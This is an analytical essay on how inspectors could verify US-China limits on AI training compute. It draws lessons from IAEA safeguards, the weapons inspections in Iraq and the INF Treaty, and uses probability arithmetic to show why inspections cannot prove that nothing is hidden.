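# Residual Uncertainty in Verifying Limits on AI Development

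## What an agreement limiting AI development would ask inspectors to check

An agreement to limit AI development commits states to restrict, or at least disclose, the building of the most powerful AI systems. The case for one rests on the fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that crosses borders or give one country a sudden military advantage. A state that held back alone would risk falling behind, so each party wants some assurance that the others are complying. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warned that even if governments could agree on rules for AI, they might be unable to verify compliance, and the agreement would then fail.

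Even after inspectors count machines, read logs and study satellite images, there is some chance that they missed a violation. This chance is the agreement's residual uncertainty. Its size depends on what the inspectors are looking for, which in most proposals is large amounts of computing power.

### Why proposals watch computing power

Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, in which computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well on its training data. This takes far too much arithmetic for ordinary processors, so developers use AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. They house these chips by the thousand in data centers, buildings with the power supply, cooling and fast internal networks that let many chips work as one machine. A common unit of computing power is the "H100-equivalent", the computing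 power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Most chips that train models can also run finished ones for users, which engineers call inference.

A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which the parties must declare a training run, or may not carry one out. Governments have already used similar thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26.

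A run's total computation is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. An H100 running at about 40% of its rated speed performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 of them reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, and 5,000 of them need about 19 months. Either way, the run takes around 70 million chip-hours. The total is the same whether the chips are in one building or twenty, provided the developer can link the buildings well enough.

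Governments fear what an AI system can do, rather than how much computation went into it, but capability is hard to inspect. Testing requires an existing model, the owner's cooperation, and some guarantee that the owner has not substituted a weaker model. The tests are also immature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants states to halt the race to more powerful AI, judged in 2026 that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. This judgment appears in MIRI's *Summary* of a longer technical study by two of its researchers, Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The study adopts compute thresholds with some reluctance. It favors rules that tie development to a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is safe, but considers the field's understanding of AI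 safety too poor to write such rules yet.

Computing power is a practical but imperfect substitute for capability. The most capable models tend to be those trained at the largest scale, and a very large run takes chips, electricity and coordination that leave traces before the model is finished. But better algorithms extract more capability from the same computation, so a run that stays under the threshold may still produce a system the threshold was meant to cover. Models can also gain new abilities without another training run by computing for longer when they answer a question. The parties would therefore have to keep revising the threshold.

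### From a sensor reading to a response

Suppose a satellite photographs a new electrical substation beside a windowless warehouse. Taking the picture is monitoring, which means collecting information about what a party does. Verification begins when analysts use the picture to judge whether that party is keeping the agreement. They check whether the site is on the list of data centers the party has declared, and consider what else could explain the power supply. The building may turn out to be a cold-storage facility, which would make the picture a false alarm.

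The evidence will often be suggestive but inconclusive. A government must then make a compliance judgment, deciding whether to treat the site as a breach, ask for more access or drop the matter. Enforcement is whatever it does about a breach. Scher and Thiergart cover only verification, which they describe as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules.

Keeping these steps separate matters because a failure at one can look like a failure at another. A government that dislikes an agreement may blame the sensors for uncertainty that it has chosen not to accept. Excellent sensors are also of little use if the parties never decided how they would respond to evidence of a violation.

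### Daley's reference case

*Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes an agreement that would limit AI training in the United States and China. Both countries would have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the types of chip the agreement lists. A run above that threshold would be lawful only if its owner had declared it and monitors could follow it.

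Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of those records and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could request managed access, a visit under conditions that protect unrelated secrets. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one. Daley suggests stricter inspection or suspending reciprocal market access. He limits the case to two countries for clarity, and says a real regime would also need the cooperation of other states that host the relevant chips and cloud services.

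This arrangement allows either country to train a model of any size, so Daley treats it as a warning agreement rather than a cap on capability. When one country starts a large training run, the other learns of it early enough to react. He concedes that this is weaker than a cap. It is attractive because neither government has to give up development to sign.

Daley still assumes that both sides want to avoid surprise, and he gives three conditions for this. Both must expect development to continue, neither can believe that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and the disadvantages of an emergency scramble to catch up must outweigh whatever a state could gain by concealment. If a large enough lead in AI turned out to be decisive, the country ahead would have no reason to give the warning that the country behind would want. Daley assumes, without trying to show, that the two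 governments have room for a bargain.

American statements support both readings. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes President Donald Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which sounds as if he believes a decisive lead is possible. She also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling it very important for the two leading AI powers to move from opacity toward transparency. A warning agreement depends on Bessent's view prevailing when the two conflict.

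The choice between a warning agreement and a cap changes less for inspectors than for governments. Under a cap, inspectors would have to confirm that declared sites were conducting no large runs, while under Daley's agreement they would confirm that the large runs at those sites were the declared ones. Both arrangements also require someone to look for undeclared runs.

### Three jobs for the inspectors

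**Checking declared activity** starts from known buildings and chips. In a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done, and inspectors test the register, for instance by re-running a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. The operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

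Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are about half a percent of what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. That is reassuring for one site, but 200 such sites would together have enough unexplained chip-hours for a whole run, so inspectors need to account for chip-hours across the network of sites as well as at each one.

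Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the accounting is hard. They call mutually trusted hardware "a tall order", and they expect a determined state to be able to disguise its workloads from simple measures such as power consumption. As one alternative, they see promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to deliver answers to users but too slow for a large distributed training run. Inspectors would check the wiring without needing to see the code.

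**Tracking new chips** means following them from the factory to the data center and making sure they stay under monitoring. Advanced chips can originate in only a few places, which makes this much easier. If the host country let them in, inspectors could start almost at once to count chips on site and install cameras to check that none leaves. In a more technical method, the chip answers signals from servers at known locations, and the delay in its reply limits how far away it can be. The weak point is the secret cryptographic key the chip uses to identify itself. Someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

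**Finding undeclared capacity** means searching for chips that a state has left off its list, whether it bought them before tracking began, smuggled them in or made them in a factory it never reported. Inspectors have no records of these chips and no known site to visit. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors would reliably find secret data centers, which is one reason they favor tracking chips instead. They also expect a state that cheats to spread its training across many modest sites, perhaps of 5,000 chips each, so monitoring may have to cover fairly small facilities. Nobody can count a hidden stock directly, so researchers can only estimate its size.

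Inspectors need proof of absence mainly in this search. When they check declared activity, they also want to know that certain chips did not take part in a secret run, but there are only so many chips and hours to account for, and good records can reduce the unexplained remainder to a harmless amount. The claim "we have declared everything" has no such limit, because it covers every other building in the country and rented machines abroad. Inspectors could disprove it by finding one hidden data center, but they could not prove it by searching any number of empty warehouses. The Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this "asymmetric burden of proof" among the field's basic challenges.

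Doing the other two jobs well does not remove the problem. Inspectors might audit every declared chip perfectly and learn nothing about a run that took place elsewhere. Tracking helps over time, because each new chip recorded is one fewer that could be hidden, but it cannot by itself account for chips that left the factory before recording began.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement like Daley's exists, and the current talks between the United States and China are not negotiations for one. At a Beijing summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping this May, the two governments agreed to open new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan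 classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She does not count them as arms control because they do not restrain development and include no verification or enforcement.

At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Inspectors could not verify this by counting chips, because the promise concerns conduct inside military commands, where outsiders can observe very little. Trump also said that he and Xi favored at least minimal guardrails for the technology. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, as the Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Trump* (2026).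 A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Export controls have a mixed effect on verification. Scher and Thiergart note that when chips are concentrated in fewer countries, a monitoring regime needs the consent of fewer governments. But Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they could still buy, as China tries to build its own supply. The more chips China makes for itself, the more inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to track new chips.

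Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Independent checks are the element closest to verification.

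Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into claims that can be checked, and caution that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development, but argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology in the meantime. An early agreement would therefore rely heavily on in-person inspections of data centers, the kind of monitoring that governments with secrets in those buildings like least.

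Daley accepts that nobody will prove the absence of violations, and he proposes three lesser aims. The other side should be able to detect consequential cheating, meaning a violation large enough to change the balance of power or the danger that the agreement addresses, early enough to respond. Monitoring should be safe enough for the inspected state to accept. The parties should state the residual uncertainty openly, so that opponents find it harder to raise the standard of proof opportunistically. He does not expect any government to achieve all three fully, because access that improves detection can also expose secrets, and restricting it leaves more doubt.

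## Why inspections cannot prove that nothing is hidden

Inspectors can sometimes prove a negative, although critics of arms control often object that nobody can. An inspector can prove that a server rack contains no H100 by opening it and checking every slot, because the number of slots is known, all of them are visible, and an H100 is too big to overlook. The same method works for a whole building if guards watch the doors and corridors so that nobody carries chips from unsearched rooms into searched ones.

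Inspectors can prove that something is absent from a complete list of places if they search every place with a reliable method and nothing moves during the search. Daley's claim that nobody will prove the absence of violations is about a country, which does not meet those conditions.

Nobody has a complete list of the places where chips could be. Satellite analysts can find large buildings that a government has not declared, but they will probably miss chips in the basement of an office block.

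Instruments also have detection limits. Thermal imaging that can reveal a large data center may not distinguish a warehouse running a few hundred chips from an ordinary one. Inspectors who find nothing can conclude, at most, that the places they searched contained nothing large enough for their instruments to detect.

Inspectors, unlike geologists drilling for copper, may be searching for something that was deliberately hidden from them. A state with chips to hide can study where inspectors have been and what their sensors detect, then put the chips where the search is weakest. An honest state may therefore end up with the same inspection report as a careful cheat, and nobody can tell from such a report alone whether a state is hiding chips.

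Chip tracking weakens this argument because inspectors can check a complete list of chips instead of searching every place where one might be hidden. If a chip on the list were hidden, they would find it missing, wherever it was. But they have no complete list of the chips that left the factory before tracking began, so some of those could be hidden without being missed.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

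Nuclear inspectors have worked with this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, starting from what each state declares. Its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) describes the task as confirming that these declarations are "correct and complete". A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if the state left nothing out. If a country accurately declares twelve data centers but omits a thirteenth, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors can check what it declared by visiting the twelve, but those visits may not reveal the thirteenth.

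The agency words its conclusions accordingly. For 74 states in 2023, it found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" and no sign that anyone had diverted declared material or misused declared sites, so it concluded that *all* nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. Another 62 states had accepted the same legal obligations, but the agency had not finished evaluating whether they had undeclared material, so it concluded only that their *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

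The IAEA reached the same narrower conclusion for 45 states that had not brought an Additional Protocol into force. This supplementary agreement, based on a model the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors access to more information and more places. The agency wrote that without the protocol, it cannot provide "credible assurance" that a state has no undeclared material.

The broader conclusion combines a statement about the agency's evidence, "We found no indication," with a claim about the country, "All material remained in peaceful activities." The agency uses judgment to infer the second from the first, after comparing the state's own reports with the agency's fieldwork and with outside information, including open sources and information from third parties. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency must also have addressed the anomalies and inconsistencies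 it found, and must see no sign of anything that "in its judgement" would be a concern.

The IAEA reaches that judgment slowly. It drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2024, adding Morocco for the first time. The count for 2025 was again 75, with 63 evaluations still under way, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, which the European Union delivered to the agency's board this June. More fieldwork would not necessarily speed up the process. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But a seal protects a container that inspectors already know about. The 2,800 commercial satellite images it bought that year are better suited to finding what nobody declared.

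Iran's case shows how long an omission can last. In June 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s. The agency reached this conclusion about two decades after the program ended. It said Iran had repeatedly failed to give credible answers and had tried to sanitize the sites.

Knowledge of declared material can also go out of date. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stopped work and then left the country. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this. A year later, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA could not report the current size, composition or whereabouts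 of Iran's enriched uranium. It does not know the exact location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which is one of Iran's 22 declared facilities. It also does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material, according to a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*. By November the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the site, which Iran had still not let it inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

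An inventory of AI chips would have the same weakness. If inspectors had to leave for a year, they would have to find the chips again when they returned instead of resuming the old count.

### How many sites inspectors would have to visit

Even when inspectors have a complete list of sites, visiting only some of them leaves a measurable chance of missing a violation. Suppose a country has 1,000 possible sites and exactly one contains illegal chips. Inspectors choose sites at random, never visit the same one twice, and always recognize a violation at a site they visit.

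If exactly one of 1,000 sites is violating the limits, and each is equally likely to be that site, inspectors have an *n*/1,000 chance of having found it after *n* visits. A 95% chance takes 950 visits. The search never becomes efficient, because each visit raises the chance by the same 0.1 percentage points.

If the cheat has spread its chips over ten of the 1,000 sites, the inspectors need to find only one of the ten. The chance that *n* visits miss all of them is

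(1,000 − *n*)/1,000 × (999 − *n*)/999 × … × (991 − *n*)/991,

with one factor for each violating site. At 258 visits the product falls just below 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. They need barely a quarter of the effort, because the cheat has given them ten chances to get lucky.

This seems to help inspectors catch the kind of cheating that Scher and Thiergart expect, in which a state spreads its training across many modest sites, but smaller sites are also easier to disguise. If inspectors recognize a violation only half the time when they visit one of the ten violating sites, they need roughly 520 visits instead of 258 for a 95% chance of detection. With a single violating site and a 90% chance of recognizing it, they cannot reach 95% in one round, because even visiting all 1,000 sites would leave a 10% chance of missing the violation.

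The list may also be incomplete. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the cheat used a site on the list, and the inspectors visit 950 of the 1,000 listed sites and recognize a violation 90% of the time. Their chance of finding the violation is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 60%. Visiting the last 50 sites would raise this only to 63%, so the inspectors would then do better to look for sites missing from the list.

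If inspectors choose sites at random, a cheat cannot predict which listed sites they will visit. This advantage disappears if the cheat can move the chips to a site that inspectors have already cleared, or if it never put them on a listed site. Real inspectors seldom choose purely at random. They follow tips and photographs, which can be far more efficient than random selection if the information is good.

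### What a clean report should change

An inspection that finds nothing lowers the probability that there is a violation. How much it does so depends on how likely the inspectors were to find a violation if there was one, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

If a government thinks each of 100 hypothetical countries has a 20% chance of cheating, it should expect 20 of them to be cheating. Inspections that catch cheating 90% of the time would expose 18 of those countries and miss two. If inspectors never raise a false alarm, the 80 honest countries would also get clean reports. Two of the 82 clean reports would then belong to cheating countries, so a clean report should lower the government's suspicion of a country from 20% to 2/82, or about 2.4%.

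A government that started with a suspicion of 50% would count 50 cheats, five of whom escape, and 50 honest countries. Its suspicion falls to 5/55, or 9.1%. In general, if *p* is the suspicion beforehand and *d* is the detection probability, the suspicion after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Governments may disagree about *d* as well as *p*. The table gives the suspicion that remains after one clean report for several combinations.

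| Suspicion beforehand | Inspections catch 90% of cheating | Inspections catch 50% | Inspections catch none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 80% | 28.6% | 66.7% | 80% |

If inspections had a real chance of exposing a cheat, finding nothing is evidence of innocence, though sometimes weak evidence. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence applies only when they had no such chance. A government that would have taken a discovery as a sign of guilt cannot consistently remain just as suspicious when inspectors find nothing, unless it believes the inspections could never have worked.

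Two governments can draw very different conclusions from the same report of no violations without either making a mistake. A government that initially put the chance of cheating at 20% and trusts the inspectors to catch most of it would lower its estimate to 2.4%. One that started at 80% and thinks inspectors catch half of all cheating would lower its estimate only to 66.7%. Further argument about the report will not resolve their disagreement, which is about the country's past conduct and the inspectors' abilities.

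A second inspection reduces suspicion only if it can catch cheats that the first one missed. If it has a 90% chance of catching a cheat, whatever happened at the first, a second clean report lowers the suspicion of the government that began at 20% from 2.4% to about 0.25%. But inspections often fail for a shared reason. Suppose the 10% of cheats who escape do so because they keep their chips underground, where the inspectors' only instrument cannot detect them. A second visit with the same instrument will miss the same cheats, so the suspicion should stay at 2.4% however many clean reports follow.

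Most real cases fall in between. Suppose 5% of cheats use a hiding place that the method can never reveal, and all other misses are due to chance. Repeated inspections can make the chance misses negligible, but no number of clean reports can lower an initial 20% suspicion of cheating below about 1.2%, or a 50% suspicion below about 4.8%.

Adding a different method can reduce uncertainty that repeating the same inspections cannot, if the new method has different blind spots. Interviews with engineers might reveal an underground data center that satellites could not detect. An agreement with hundreds of inspections a year may therefore provide less assurance than one with far fewer that also lets inspectors see purchase records and interview staff privately.

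### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Governments disagreed about one such case, Iraq, for twelve years. After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and its missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA oversaw the nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

Both had the right to inspect any site without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, called this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever put into practice. Tucker had served as an UNSCOM inspector, and his main lesson was that this access is useful only if inspectors know which sites to inspect.

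The inspectors quickly uncovered an Iraqi nuclear weapons program that employed thousands of scientists. *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress (Squassoni, 2003), compares it to the Manhattan Project. Iraq had been a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout, with material under IAEA safeguards, but neither the IAEA nor American intelligence agencies had detected the program before the war.

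US analysts had photographs of part of Iraq's enrichment programme, showing large saucer-shaped objects that they could not explain. In June 1991 a human source helped an IAEA team work out that these were calutrons, electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes by weight, an enrichment method that most specialists had nearly forgotten. The photographs were good enough, but the analysts did not know what they were looking at, and more photographs of the same kind might not have helped them.

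Iraq's declarations were a further obstacle. In a pattern that Tucker calls "cheat and retreat", Iraq admitted only what inspectors had exposed, announced that it had now disclosed everything, and waited for the next discovery. Over time its declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments, because Iraqi officials were telling the inspectors what the inspectors already knew. Such a declaration will pass most tests of correctness. A country could do the same with its data centers by declaring every site visible from orbit and no others.

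Inspectors can still detect an omission through inconsistencies in what they are told or shown. Iraq declared that only ten scientists had worked on its biological warfare program. UNSCOM noticed that the list had senior officials and technicians but hardly anyone in between, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part. At Al Hakam, a desert plant that supposedly made pesticide and animal feed, the drying equipment could produce particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to stay in the air and enter human lungs. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had intended the plant for biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996. Inspectors of AI data centers might look for similar mismatches between a site's declared chips and its electricity bill or staff.

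In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Papers that came to light afterward showed that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons and, in late 1990, had begun a crash program to build a nuclear bomb from material under IAEA safeguards. UNSCOM had already gathered considerable evidence of illicit biological work on its own. But its inspectors had searched for four years with extraordinary legal powers, and they learned some of the most important facts only after he defected.

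Hans Blix headed the IAEA in 1991 and later led the UN inspectors who returned to Iraq. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he pointed out that the Kamel papers exposed lies about the past but did not lead anyone to a hidden weapon. *After Non-Detection, What?* (Friend, 2003) reports that Kamel claimed Iraq had destroyed its stocks as early as 1991, but also said the regime had kept blueprints, molds and data so that it could start again.

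After this, governments had new proof that Iraq lied, which raises *p*, and that inspectors could miss a major program for years, which lowers *d*. Both changes make a clean report less reassuring.

### From "unaccounted for" to "exists"

UNSCOM destroyed a great many weapons, including, by Squassoni's totals, 38,500 chemical munitions and 480,000 liters of chemical agent. But when it left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, nobody could establish what had happened to about 31,600 chemical munitions, 550 mustard gas bombs and 4,000 tons of the chemicals from which Iraq made its agents. The missile account was much more complete. Inspectors had accounted for all but two of the roughly 130 Soviet-supplied Scuds that remained after the war.

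Inspectors calculate such gaps by taking what a state made or imported and subtracting what it used and what it can show it destroyed. They describe the remainder as unaccounted for. Suppose a state's records show that it produced 1,000 tonnes of a chemical agent, fired 700 in a war and destroyed 250. The other 50 tonnes may be in a bunker, or the army may have fired 750 tonnes and recorded 700, which would not be a surprising error in wartime. Any error in the figures affects the remainder, and inspectors cannot tell from the remainder alone whether it reflects an error or a hidden stockpile.

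Iraq had made its accounts much harder to verify. In 1991 it secretly destroyed missiles, chemical and biological weapons and many of the relevant documents without inspectors present. UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), later concluded that this had made a full accounting impossible (*Observations and Lessons Learned*). When Iraq offered in 2003 to help measure the anthrax it had poured into the ground years before, UNMOVIC's experts doubted that the method would work. So even if Iraq was telling the truth about the destruction, it had destroyed its best evidence.

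Braut-Hegghammer (2004) argues in *Disarming Iraq?* that some gaps would be unsurprising in any attempt to account for weapons across a whole country. Several governments nevertheless took Iraq's gaps as a sign that it intended to keep weapons, because it had tried to keep them before. That record was a fair reason for suspicion, but the size of a gap is a poor guide to how much of it consists of weapons, and a government that treats all of it as a stockpile goes well beyond the evidence.

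On February 14, 2003, the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that a document from Iraq suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against jumping to the conclusion that Iraq still had the chemicals, but added that the possibility was "also not excluded" (*Blix Reports to U.N. Security Council on Iraqi Inspections* (2003)). He said Iraq should either hand them over or present credible evidence that they did not exist. He thought Iraq, not the inspectors, was responsible for finding this evidence.

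That last demand was hard to meet. UNMOVIC's history of the inspections records that, after Kamel's defection, the burden fell increasingly on Iraq to show that it had nothing left. It concludes: "Proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections." Friend saw some merit in placing the burden on the inspected state, asking whether states whose behavior is seriously ambiguous should have to prove a negative, or at least meet a higher standard than others. He noted that this was already happening in practice to Iran and North Korea.

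The usual counterexample to UNMOVIC's pessimism is South Africa, which dismantled its nuclear weapons and then worked openly with IAEA inspectors for two years. Other governments accepted its account, although South Africa did not prove that nothing was hidden either. It gave inspectors enough records and access to reconstruct what it had made, which brought them closer to a complete list. It also gave them little reason to suspect it of lying. Squassoni notes that many observers thought the South African government had acted because it knew it would soon lose power. Outsiders could therefore see a motive for honesty that they could not see in Iraq.

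A state that limits its AI development could avoid Iraq's mistake by recording what happens to its chips before any agreement takes effect. Chips burn out, and owners sell or scrap old ones. If nobody records this, inspectors will later find fewer chips than the country bought, and a rival may assume that all the missing ones are in a secret data center. Keeping the serial numbers and inviting a witness when destroying chips in bulk would be a small burden compared with that suspicion.

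### What 750 inspections settled

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on November 27, 2002, under threat of an American invasion. In mid-February, after UNMOVIC had made more than 400 inspections, its head, Hans Blix, reported that all had come without notice and that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any in advance. His teams had used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried structures and had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples. The results so far agreed with Iraq's declarations. By the time the inspectors withdrew in March 2003, UNMOVIC and the IAEA had carried out about 750 inspections at 550 sites.

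The inspectors did find a dozen empty chemical warheads, and later a few more. An intelligence tip led them to a private house, where they found documents mostly about enriching uranium with lasers. They also established that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly farther than the permitted 150 km. Blix asked the Security Council whether the warheads were part of a larger hidden stockpile or remnants of one that had long ceased to exist, and left the question open.

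It is hard to say how much assurance the 750 inspections should have given. Nobody knew how many possible hiding places Iraq had, so the share covered by the 550 inspected sites was unknown. Blix acknowledged that his inspectors did not know "every cave and corner" of the country. The visits were also not independent tests, because many relied on the same list of previously inspected sites or the same foreign tips, and all of those would have missed a store that was absent from both.

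In the June 2003 interview he said that some "residue of uncertainty" always remains, however good the inspections, and that his teams in Iraq had still been relatively far from reaching that point, so more work could have reduced the doubt. Anthrax was the banned weapon he came closest to saying Iraq still had. There were strong indications that Iraq had not destroyed all its anthrax in 1991, but after going through the evidence with his scientists, he decided that the evidence was not compelling. He never told the Security Council either that Iraq had disarmed or that it had kept weapons.

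Senior American officials had much less faith in the search. In February 2003 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told a Senate committee that inspectors had little chance of finding weapons unless Saddam provided data and unrestricted access. According to Squassoni, people who held this view took obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding something, found little reassurance in cooperation, and saw a failure to find weapons as an illustration of how weak inspections were.

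Tenet's premise had some basis, given what inspectors had missed before 1991. Someone who began 80% sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought inspections would find them only 10% of the time, would still be 78% sure after a clean report. But they should also have admitted that inspections could do little to settle the question, and that their 78% confidence rested almost entirely on other evidence. Squassoni suspected that judgments of Iraq's compliance had depended more on assumptions about how well inspections worked than on any threshold of evidence.

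The other evidence turned out to be poor. After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent their own search team, the Iraq Survey Group. According to Braut-Hegghammer, it found no large stores of chemical or biological weapons and no unequivocal evidence that Iraq had resumed producing them or restarted its nuclear weapons program after 1998. Iraq had worked on missiles with forbidden ranges, but none of those projects included chemical or biological warheads. The group's second leader was Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM who had argued in 2000 that an international organization could not disarm a country by coercion.

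Many people have taken this outcome as a vindication of the inspectors, and it does support them on one point. Unlike the intelligence agencies, they did not mistake gaps in the accounts for weapons. Friend observed that skeptics had always worried about false negatives from inspections (clean reports on guilty states), and that Iraq had exposed the neglected danger of false positives from intelligence.

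But we can learn very little from the outcome about whether UNMOVIC would have found a stockpile, since there seems to have been no large one to find. Incompetent inspectors would also have returned a clean report, and it would have been just as accurate. Evidence about detection has to come from the years when Iraq was hiding things, and that record is mixed. Inspectors missed the crash nuclear program until Kamel defected. But UNMOVIC reports that Iraq tried to conceal some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993, and halted them once regular monitoring was in place. UNMOVIC also concluded that a heavily guarded program could not be hidden in its entirety from effective inspections. It had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but a large program does give inspectors many chances to notice something, as the ten-site example suggests.

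The Iraq Survey Group had advantages that treaty inspectors do not have. Coalition forces occupied the country and held many senior officials in custody, and no Iraqi minders followed the group's staff. Even so, its findings were statements about what it had not found. In 2003 Mahdi Shukur Ubaydi, who had led Iraq's uranium enrichment program before 1991, handed over blueprints and parts for a gas centrifuge that he had buried in his garden on Saddam's orders. One centrifuge is far too little for a weapons program, but UN inspectors had not found these items in years of inspections.

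## Which violations matter, and how early they must be found

Inspectors missed Ubaydi's buried centrifuge parts for years, but this did little harm. A government that accepts it will never find every violation has to decide which ones it can miss without serious harm.

The usual standard is that inspectors should be able to find violations large enough to matter, and find them early enough for the other side to respond before the violator benefits. Arms controllers call the second requirement timely detection.

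### Nitze's formula

The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze gave the best-known definition of effective verification during Senate hearings on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. If the other side exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", he said, the United States had to be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side any benefit from the violation (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

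Under this definition, inspectors can miss a violation without failing if it is too small to matter. Several violations of the INF Treaty were that small. A 1993 US government report listed six Soviet violations from the period in which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles. In one, Soviet crews briefly parked missiles and launchers just outside two elimination sites. In another, officials refused for ten days to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, attributed most of the violations to sloppiness and judged none of them militarily significant.

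A seventh case was more serious. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a missile type covered by the treaty, and the United States learned that three Eastern European countries had them. The Soviet Union had left 72 of these missiles out of its declaration, and American monitoring had missed them. But 72 missiles were about 4% of the number destroyed, and the US government decided that they were no reason to delay the next treaty.

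Small violations can also add up. In 1992 Secretary of State James A. Baker III repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate and added that inspectors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations, even when these posed no immediate risk. An AI agreement would need the same requirement, because a developer could split a run of 10^26 operations into ten runs of 10^25, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Inspectors would therefore have to total the computation from every run that went into a model.

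### The same idea in numbers

The IAEA has set figures for both the size of violation that matters and the deadline for detecting it. It measures size in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. Current values include 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium came to more than ten significant quantities, and the part that inspectors had not verified came to less than a fifth of one.

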